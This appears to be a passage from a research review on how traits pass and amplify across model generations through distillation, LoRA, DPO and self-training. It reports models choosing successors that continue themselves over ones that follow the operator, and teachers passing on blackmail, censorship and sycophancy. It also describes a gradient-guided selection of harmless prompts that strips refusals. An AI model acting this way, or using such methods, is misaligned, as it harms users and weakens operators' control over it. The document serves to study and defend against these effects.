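### How much depends on the training method

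The strongest objection so far concerns a cheap method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose width is the rank $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

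Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in open models was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank. For Qwen2.5-7B, it peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning their frequencies directly or by adopting the preference that produced them, and that at some ranks LoRA leads the student to adopt the preference.

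The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original rate was 8.9%. Switching off the correction at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. Such a fragile effect is less dangerous in one sense, but a developer who tests the student with a different prompt from the one used in training may miss it.

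Other experiments support part of the objection. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer from training all the weights of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) confirms that LoRA strengthens the effect but casts doubt on the importance of a middling rank. With the best learning rate (step size) for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased to 256. Training all the weights on about 26,000 examples produced no transfer.

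Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA nevertheless overstates the case. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, with plain gradient descent. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains those results. Even an effect limited to LoRA would concern many developers, because LoRA is common in services that let customers fine-tune a model.

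Tang and colleagues also tested whether a trait passes only when the teacher and student share a starting point. They varied the teacher, the student and the training settings, and counted the students that were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
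| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't strictly need the same starting weights, at least in models this small. Without them, the effect usually shrinks to a few points or less, although one student gained 61. Transfer between models with different starting weights may occur partly because some of the signal is not specific to one model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws at the same frequencies, the Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect, while the OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work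 in which just shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

The practical remedy is to use a teacher that does not share the student's starting weights, ideally one from another model family. A different checkpoint from the same family may also help, but models with different product names can share starting weights, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do. Self-distillation cannot use this remedy because the teacher and student start from the same model.

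On-policy distillation does not solve the problem either, because the teacher's probabilities carry the trait. Tang and colleagues found that this kind of training passed on preferences in fewer steps than training on the teacher's numbers. A few hundred pieces of text, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Removing the names of ten animals from the loss made the transfer much weaker but did not eliminate it.

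*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result for misaligned teachers. Filtering out 15% to 20% of the student's text made no difference to how misaligned the student became after three passes through the data. In every version, the students remained less misaligned than their teachers, but this does not establish whether an inherited trait grows or fades over further generations.

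A developer also can't reliably judge the risk from how strongly the teacher shows the trait. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on synthetic documents to give them the preference. Teachers whose documents had the preference at the start were about as biased as those whose documents had it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias.

### Traits that Gemini models inherit

The best evidence from realistic data comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which examined three odd traits in Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived office scenario. Google DeepMind had earlier found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from the combination of pretraining (the first stage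 of training, on ordinary text) and SFT, not from later reinforcement learning.

To find the source of the traits, the team trained the pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo, an open model, changing only which teacher wrote the answers. The student again doubted the date and used blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from the Olmo data, where QwQ and DeepSeek R1 had written them. Answers from two other model families, Kimi and GLM, gave similar results to the Olmo data. Negative emotion, however, decreased when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

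The team then looked for smaller sets of prompts that affected whether each trait appeared. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. The trait appeared when Gemini answered only these prompts, and disappeared when other models answered them and Gemini answered the rest. Yet deleting the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

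These results suggest that when a filter removes some of the teacher's answers and nothing replaces them, the student can still generalise from the teacher's other answers. If another model answers those prompts instead, the student gets a different example to follow. Rosser and Lee had the same difficulty with Olmo, as targeted filtering barely affected most of the habits they studied, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid.

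*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with open models from different families. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, used blackmail in nearly every run of one version of the scenario. The student, an Nvidia Nemotron model that rarely used blackmail, trained on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts.

| Training data for the student | Runs with blackmail |
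|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B, the rest by Gemma | 8.7% |

The trait did not transfer to every student. A smaller Qwen model almost never used blackmail after training on Gemma's answers, so transfer may depend on the student's abilities or earlier training.

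In another of Conmy's experiments, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The student, a small Llama model, learned from 20,000 of Qwen's answers to general prompts. Only four of those answers touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and even with those four removed, the student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with Qwen's answers raised this to 48%. When a more honest model answered the 660 prompts instead, the rate fell to about 5%.

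Google DeepMind argues that subliminal learning did not cause the Gemini results, since the teacher and student had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, which weakens that argument, but the effect was usually too small to overturn it. The importance of roleplay and dates also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the student generalises from milder or related behaviour left in the data. The censorship result is harder to explain this way, though Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible.

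Replacing the teacher on selected prompts is the most effective remedy in these experiments, but a developer has to know which prompts to select, and the connection between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious in advance. The replacement teacher can also pass on traits of its own. Qwen3.5-9B reduced blackmail in one of Conmy's experiments but passed on censorship in another.

### A model that helps to choose its successor's data

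A trait could also reach the next generation because the current model selects the training data. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied how a model's view of what "I" refers to affects it. They made five versions of each of five open models, and each version learned to describe itself as a different thing: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that contained statements about identity but no wishes, plans or value judgements.

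In one test, the model had to prepare the training data for its successor. The data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different view of the self. The model could keep the groups equal or increase one to half of the total.

| The model's trained view of itself | Increased its own group | Kept the shares equal | Increased another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 77% | 8% | 15% |
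| Running process | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Model family | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Goal | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Preferences | 67% | 9% | 24% |

The original models, which had not been trained to favour a view, kept the shares equal in 33% of responses, so they already changed the mixture most of the time. Training mainly affected which group the models increased.

In a second test, models chose how their successor should relate to them and to the operator, the person or organisation in charge. In 96% of responses, the original models chose a successor that follows the operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of responses, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves.

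Hao and Ho interpret this as a tendency for models to reproduce themselves. A simpler explanation for the first test is that a model trained on 1,200 statements of one view treats that view as correct, and so recommends it to its successor. The results for the running process fit this explanation, because the model still favoured its own group even though no successor can be the same self by that definition. A third test was meant to separate the two explanations. The models usually chose to have the successor keep the goal or preferences they identified with, rather than teach it a new identity based on different ones. But the original models made similar choices, so the training doesn't explain that pattern.

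All of these tests were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, so no model actually changed a dataset, and each version came from a single training run. A developer's simplest precaution is to have people, or a model unconnected to the one being replaced, choose the mixture of training data. An older checkpoint of the same model might not be independent enough, because the versions that identified with their whole model family favoured their own group most often.

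## Rare bad habits: when they grow and when they fade

A student that picks up a bad habit from its teacher may show it less often, equally often, or more often than the teacher did. If the habit appears in 1% of the teacher's answers and 1% of the student's, the student has inherited it. Trait amplification means that the habit becomes more frequent or more extreme from generation to generation. The difference matters most for rare habits. A harmless quirk that stays at 1 answer in 1,000 remains a minor nuisance however long the chain lasts, but one that grows can start out too rare for an ordinary test to detect and become the assistant's normal behaviour.

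### Multiplying the odds

Growth is easiest to follow in odds, the share of answers that have the habit divided by the share that don't. A habit found in 1 answer of 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. If every round multiplies the odds by the same factor $k$, the share $p_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=k^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

While the habit is rare, $k$ plays the same role as $L$ did for inherited errors, but growth slows as the habit becomes common. The table starts with the habit in 1 of every 1,000 answers.

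| Factor per round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.17% | 0.62% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 51% | 99.9% |

With a factor of 2, the habit reaches about half of all answers in ten rounds. With a factor of 1.2, it is still below 1% after ten rounds and takes 38 rounds to reach half. After three rounds, a test of 100 random prompts would miss even the faster-growing habit about 45% of the time.

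Plain copying leaves a habit's frequency unchanged on average (a factor of 1), so the habit grows steadily only if something favours it in every round. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out how much a selector contributes. Their example was the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick the one they like, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that can train later models.

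Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user picks picture $x$ from $K$ candidates with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ expresses how much the user likes it. The next model trains only on the chosen pictures. If $K$ is very large and the model learns its data perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb E_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

Suppose every answer with a certain habit scores $\Delta$ higher than every answer without it. The denominator is the same for both kinds, so each round multiplies the odds of the habit by $k=e^{\Delta}$. With fewer candidates, selection is weaker. For a rare habit, their general formula gives

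$$k=\frac{K\,e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+K-1}.$$

If a judge model prefers an answer with the habit to one without it by two to one, $k$ is 1.33 with two candidates, 1.6 with four and 1.88 with sixteen. So a developer who samples more answers per prompt to keep only the best also gives the judge's quirks more influence.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises every round until the model produces only top-scoring output. They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, generating 50,000 images a round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward did not target a particular class, but some classes still displaced others because the classifier's confidence varied by class. Rewarding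 one quality can therefore amplify another that tends to accompany it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward of this kind affected a released assistant. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

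Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this optional setting asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

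The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread further, the team tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if the rate tripled from 3% to 9% of answers with the prompt, it would also triple from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. The increase without the prompt is easy to overlook, but it affects far more users.

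OpenAI describes a loop that could keep the tic going. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then uses the tic more often, developers reuse its answers for SFT, and SFT makes the tic more frequent still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

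In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

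OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's preference and the contents of the SFT data, but inferred the causal links between them. It says cautiously that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training, and that later training "can" spread a rewarded tic. OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward, or one without the reused answers. Either the reward or the reused answers could explain the goblins in GPT-5.5, because its training began before anyone had found the faulty reward. If that reward was still active, GPT-5.5 may have learned much of the habit from the reward instead of inheriting it through the data.

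The odds factor is also unknown. The creature versions scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, but that figure doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI also gives no figures for a model trained after the repair, so it is too early to say whether filtering the words was enough. The case does show that an unwanted habit became more common over several releases, and that at least one reward favoured it.

### Seven traits copied again and again

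A habit is much less likely to grow when training doesn't reward it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits in language models and had each generation learn from the last. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and misalignment that showed up as reckless financial advice.

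Each run began with a small set of examples of the trait. After training on these, the seeded model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. The original model then trained on those answers by SFT and wrote the data for the next generation. In a second version, the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers. Both versions used restarted training, and neither used a judge to select the data.

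GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth or any later generation was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

With enough data, traits mostly stayed level. Bliss held steady when each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted for 20 generations without growing. With very little data, the results were erratic. Belief in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth generation. In the document version, only 12 of 270 trials (4%) showed amplification. For Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew at 30 documents per generation but stayed level or faded at 50.

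The cases of growth in chat training were also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated several of them with the same seeded model but new random draws, and the trait grew in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. The second figure exaggerates the fragility a little, because a retrained model often failed to acquire the trait at all and had nothing to pass on. Small changes in seeding had large effects. Fourteen seed examples of hopelessness took the score past 5, sixteen past 40 and eighteen past 80. Even the first figure is low, given that the team repeated only set-ups in which a trait had already grown once. Some of the original cases were probably luck, especially as a single high score from the fourth generation on was enough to count as growth.

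When a habit grew, it usually damaged the answers too. A model that expressed a belief in luck reached almost the top score while writing little except lucky emojis, and models that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies or the user's own words. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, because a developer would notice that such a model is useless. Sycophancy was an exception. Where it grew, the answers stayed fluent but praised users for stopping their medication, so a check for broken text would have missed the most harmful case.

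The experiments used models with up to 70 billion weights and trained them with LoRA on at most about a thousand examples per generation, so they don't show what happens at the scale of a commercial assistant. But more data made the traits steadier, so traits that grow by chance should be less of a problem at that scale.

### Growth without a judge

Other experiments have found that bad habits can grow steadily with no reward and no judge. The clearest example is the political leaning of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of the same articles, the next generation trained on those continuations, and so on for ten generations.

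A separate classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any of this training, 53.7% after training on the human articles, and 67.6% by the sixth synthetic generation, after which the share levelled off. Over those six generations, the odds of a right-leaning label grew by an average factor of about 1.10 per generation. The same factor would take a habit from 1 answer in 1,000 to only 2.6 in 1,000 after ten generations, so a small increase in odds per generation becomes visible much sooner in a common habit than in a rare one.

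The most likely source of the push is how the model wrote its articles. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, which normally means taking the most probable token every time. If a right-leaning phrase has a probability of 55% and the alternative 45%, the model always writes the right-leaning one. Always selecting the most common option should make rare habits rarer, and left-leaning articles were rare from the start, at only about 5% of GPT-2's output.

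The text also deteriorated over the ten generations, and the classifier had learned from ordinary journalism, so its labels for the later articles are less reliable. Wang and colleagues argue that the growth in bias and the decline in quality have separate causes. Of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons in the layers they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with bias and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 or so expected by chance. This fits their view, but a correlation cannot establish what caused either change.

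Verbal tics can grow in the same way. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained GPT-2 and four other small models on their own text, starting each round from the previous round's weights. After ten rounds, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often, hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often, and em-dashes 29% more often. Question marks fell by 92% and exclamation marks by 99%.

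Even the connectives grew by only about 9% per round. Liu's explanation is that words that fit into any sentence spread, while constructions that need several grammatical steps die out. The pattern was statistically significant across all five models together but not for GPT-2 alone, and exclamation marks fit it only with an extra assumption. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition, which may account for some of the change.

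Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) offer a more general theory in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. The theory models a chain of learners that start with the same expectations, much like students in restarted training. Each learner uses those expectations to find the most probable explanation for its predecessor's data, then writes new data from that explanation alone. Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on a single explanation at a peak of the learners' initial expectations. If two styles of answer seem almost equally likely at first, the slightly favoured one can take over completely. A filter between generations can prevent this by removing data that fits an unwanted explanation.

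According to this theory, a chain strengthens what the original model was already inclined to do. It would reinforce GPT-2's political leaning, but a mystical persona planted with a few dozen examples would more likely fade. Guo and colleagues interpret the end state of their ten-generation experiment the same way. The proof assumes that each learner commits to a single explanation, which is only roughly true of a model that samples varied answers. Ren and colleagues tested the theory mainly on puzzles, passing examples from one model's output into the next model's prompt, so the theory is at best an approximate guide to training.

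### Why continued preference training adds up

Roe and colleagues also tried DPO, and some traits grew reliably under it. To simulate users who always prefer the newest model, they paired a chosen answer from the latest generation with a rejected one from the original model. Each generation started from the previous generation's weights and trained on 40 to 160 pairs.

In Qwen3-4B, belief in luck and bliss grew strongly under this regime, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Most models remained coherent, although their sentences became very short. When Roe and colleagues restarted each generation from the original weights, growth mostly disappeared. It remained only in the set-up with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where it stopped after the second generation.

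Continued training made traits grow reliably only when it was combined with a preference that pointed the same way every time. When Roe and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting, no trait grew significantly. Continued SFT on hopelessness was about as erratic as restarted SFT.

A formula helps to explain why the combination matters. DPO derives from the problem of maximising a reward $r$ while paying a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best solution is

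$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If answers with a trait earn $\Delta$ more reward, their odds in the new model are $k=e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times their odds in the reference model. In restarted training, the reference is always the original model, so with a fixed reward every generation ends up in the same place. In continued training as Roe and colleagues set it up, the reference is the previous generation, so the factors multiply:

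$$\text{restarted: odds}_n=k\,\text{odds}_0,\qquad\text{continued: odds}_n=k^n\,\text{odds}_0=e^{n\Delta/\beta}\,\text{odds}_0.$$

With $k=1.2$, a trait that appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers rises to 1.2 in 1,000 and stays there under restarted training, but reaches half of all answers after 38 rounds of continued training. In continued training, the penalty measures only the change from the previous generation, which is small each time. After $n$ rounds, the result is the same as one round with the penalty cut to $\beta/n$. Ferbach and colleagues derived the same relationship for curated data, where $t$ rounds of selection from very many candidates match one round of reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$.

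Roe and colleagues did not prove this explanation for the difference. They write more generally of a "compounding pressure" away from the original model. The formula also assumes a fixed reward and training that runs until it reaches the optimum, and their experiment met neither condition. Their pairs changed every round, and the preference gets stronger as the gap between the newest model and the original widens. Applied strictly to such pairs, the formula predicts growth even in restarted training at the values of $\beta$ they used. They mostly saw no growth there, probably because each generation trained only briefly, with a single pass over a small dataset.

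### Restarting, fresh data and better rewards

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. Restarting from the original weights does this by resetting the reference model, but it discards any improvements stored only in the weights.

Restarting does not undo what has accumulated in the data. In the model that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, each generation learns the distribution of the answers that the selector kept, whichever weights it starts from. A developer could restart every round, let the same biased judge pick from the newest model's answers, and still see the odds multiply by $k$ each time. OpenAI's loop through reused SFT data could work this way. Roe and colleagues did not test restarted SFT with a biased judge, so their reassuring results don't cover this case.

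Mixing in data from outside the loop limits growth even when selection is biased. Let a share $s$ of each generation's data be selected answers from the last model, and let the rest come from a fixed source in which the habit has frequency $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Selection from $K$ candidates can multiply a habit's frequency by at most $K$. Provided that $sK$ is less than 1 and the chain starts from the fixed source's frequencies, it follows from Ferbach and colleagues' analysis that

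$$p_n\le p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\frac{1-s}{1-sK}.$$

If a third of the data consists of answers each chosen from a pair, a habit can at most double, however many rounds follow and however strongly the judge favours it. With four candidates per prompt, a limit on growth is guaranteed only if selected answers make up less than a quarter of the data. These figures assume the worst case, and weaker selection allows more synthetic data. In the photograph experiment, a mixture with two thirds real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose.

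Outside data protects only against habits that it doesn't contain. When Wang and colleagues mixed 10% of the human articles into every generation, 42% of articles in the tenth generation were right-leaning, compared with a peak of 68% without this measure. Keeping all earlier data worked about as well. But when they started with only centrist articles, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite the same 10% mix. They call this amplification too, although the model may simply have been moving closer to its training data, which was entirely centrist.

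The limit is also harder to maintain if somebody manipulates the selection. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect against deliberately harmful choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds to the theory the possibility that the model changes users' tastes. If people grow used to a mannerism and begin to reward it, $k$ can rise during the chain even if nobody changes the training method. Fresh data still has a stabilising effect in that analysis.

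The most direct remedy is to change the reward so that $k$ falls to 1 or below. OpenAI's audit suggests a way to find where this is needed. Before a pattern has spread, a developer can compare the scores of answers to the same task with and without it. This only catches patterns that somebody thought to look for, and no one designed the Nerdy reward with goblins in mind. Roe and colleagues suggest starting with unwanted traits that human raters tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

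## Refusals that erode when a model trains on its own harmless answers

A chain can lose good behaviour even if nobody plants a bad trait, no judge favours one, and every answer in the first round is harmless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two assistants, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, on their own answers while the teacher saw one extra word of praise, "Excellent". Both models refused most harmful requests before the training but complied with nearly all of them afterwards. The team calls this gradual loss of refusals progressive misalignment.

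### One word of praise, many times over

The training used only 20 prompts, all written by another model, GPT 5.6 Sol. They asked for help with things like building explosives, stealing passwords or injuring somebody. Qwen at first refused 19 of them outright. Phi-4 more often changed the subject, for instance by explaining how to protect a password. A few of the Phi-4 answers labelled "safe" were not entirely safe. When asked about improvised weapons, for example, it declined but then discussed household objects that could be used in self-defence.

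At each step, the model writes one answer to one prompt and trains on it by self-distillation. The cue $f$ is the extra text that only the teacher sees. In the off-policy version, the model reads the cue before writing the answer. In the on-policy version, it answers without the cue, and the teacher then sees that answer and the cue before scoring each token. Each generation lasts one small update, after which the new weights serve as both student and teacher for the next step. The Qwen model with the highest compliance had gone through the 20 prompts six times, or 120 updates.

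The team also tried the cue "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests. When the team added either cue to the original models' prompts without any training, compliance stayed about the same or fell, so neither cue works as a hidden plea for help.

The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which appeared in training. A judge model labels each answer as refusal or compliance. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen. Off-policy training with "I like Owls" raised it to 89% for Phi-4. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen with "I like Owls". A second test, StrongREJECT, showed a similar pattern. The loss of refusals did not show up in scores on mathematics and instruction-following.

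These figures are close to the worst case. The team discarded versions that produced more than 5% broken text, then reported the version with the highest combined score for harmful compliance on a separate set of questions. Models that trained for too long wrote nonsense, such as endless repetitions of the cue. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might see much less erosion.

### Friendly users and harmless questions

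A fixed word of praise is artificial, so the team replaced it with a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B. The user had two versions, an enthusiastic learner and a practical person who valued usefulness. In on-policy training, the user read each answer and praised it, for example with "I appreciate the clear and firm response". In off-policy training, the user said beforehand how they liked explanations presented. Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training.

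The simulated user was told to accept refusals but also to give only positive feedback, so once a harmful answer appeared, it praised that too. Real users would sometimes object. Still, the model refused at first, so its refusals began to erode while the simulated user was praising them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues next asked whether the training prompts had to be harmful. In preliminary trials, random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, so the team searched for harmless prompts that would. They first collected pairs of answers to harmful questions: a compliant answer $y^+$ from a model that was already misaligned, and a safe answer $y^-$ from the original. The average gap in log-probability per token,

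$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}\right],$$

measures how much a model prefers compliance on the set of harmful questions $\mathcal H$. For each harmless prompt, the team calculated the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that one step of self-distillation would cause. They then estimated its effect on $J$ as $\nabla J\cdot\Delta\theta$. The model trained only on the prompts with the highest estimates, and the team repeated the selection as the weights changed.

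| Model and test | Before | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, SORRY-Bench | 31% | 53% | 83% |
| Phi-4 14B, SORRY-Bench | 26% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3 14B, StrongREJECT | 11% | no significant rise | 24% |
| Phi-4 14B, StrongREJECT | 4% | 18% | 21% |

This is closer to an attack than an accident, because the search needs a misaligned model to guide it. But it shows that a developer cannot make the training safe just by checking that every prompt is harmless.

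Two further experiments suggest deliberate selection may not always be necessary. The first mixed five of the harmful prompts with 15 ordinary ones, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year. Off-policy compliance still reached 72% for Qwen and 90% for Phi-4. On-policy compliance was only 14% for Qwen but reached 75% for Phi-4. The paper says mixtures generally did less damage than harmful prompts alone, but Phi-4's off-policy compliance was 99% when a quarter of the prompts were harmless and 94% when none were. The training settings varied and each mixture produced only one model, so small differences mean little.

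In the second experiment, the team trained on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest estimates, hoping these would be safe. Qwen's compliance fell to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, but Phi-4's rose to 55% and 47%. Phi-4's result fits poorly with the idea that harmless prompts raise compliance only when someone selects them for that purpose. The paper gives no figures for the preliminary trials with random prompts, so it is hard to judge how reassuring those trials are, especially for Phi-4.

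Larger models lost more of their refusals. The team ran off-policy training with "Excellent" on six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The smallest became slightly less compliant with harmful requests, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Small models complied more often before training, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives self-distillation more to copy. The trend may flatten, because the 14-billion model's compliance had already risen by 66 points on SORRY-Bench in the main experiment. Nobody has tested models above 32 billion weights or families other than these two.

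### The moving teacher

In one of three controls, which used the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same, even though the team again picked the version that scored worst. Self-distillation therefore does not always erode refusals, and its effect depends on the content of the cue.

In the second control, the original models trained by ordinary SFT on the 20 answers the first teacher wrote, and their compliance fell slightly. The third control kept the distillation loss but froze the teacher at its original weights, and compliance again did not rise. Because the frozen teacher supplied the same 20 answers throughout, this control does not separate the effect of updating the teacher from the effect of training on new answers. In the recursive runs, as the model began to comply with the training prompts, it trained on its own harmful answers, so only the early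 rounds used harmless data.

A simplified calculation shows why freezing the teacher could make such a difference. Let $\pi_n$ be the model after $n$ rounds, and suppose the student learns to behave without the cue exactly as the teacher behaved with it. Then

$$\text{frozen: }\pi_n(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x,f),\qquad\text{recursive: }\pi_{n+1}(y\mid x)=\pi_n(y\mid x,f).$$

With a frozen teacher, the student learns the cue's effect once and then stops changing, whereas with a recursive teacher the cue acts again on a model that has already learned its effect. If a cue multiplied the odds of a compliant answer by 1.5 each time, a model that started at 1% would rise to about 1.5% and stay there with a frozen teacher, but would reach 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty with a recursive one. Without the cue, teacher and student would be identical, so the loss would be zero and the student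 would not change.

### Why the first few words matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first tokens and that each round builds on the previous shift. They compared the trained Qwen model with the original at every position in its answers. The KL divergence between the two models grew during training, and most of it was in the first few tokens.

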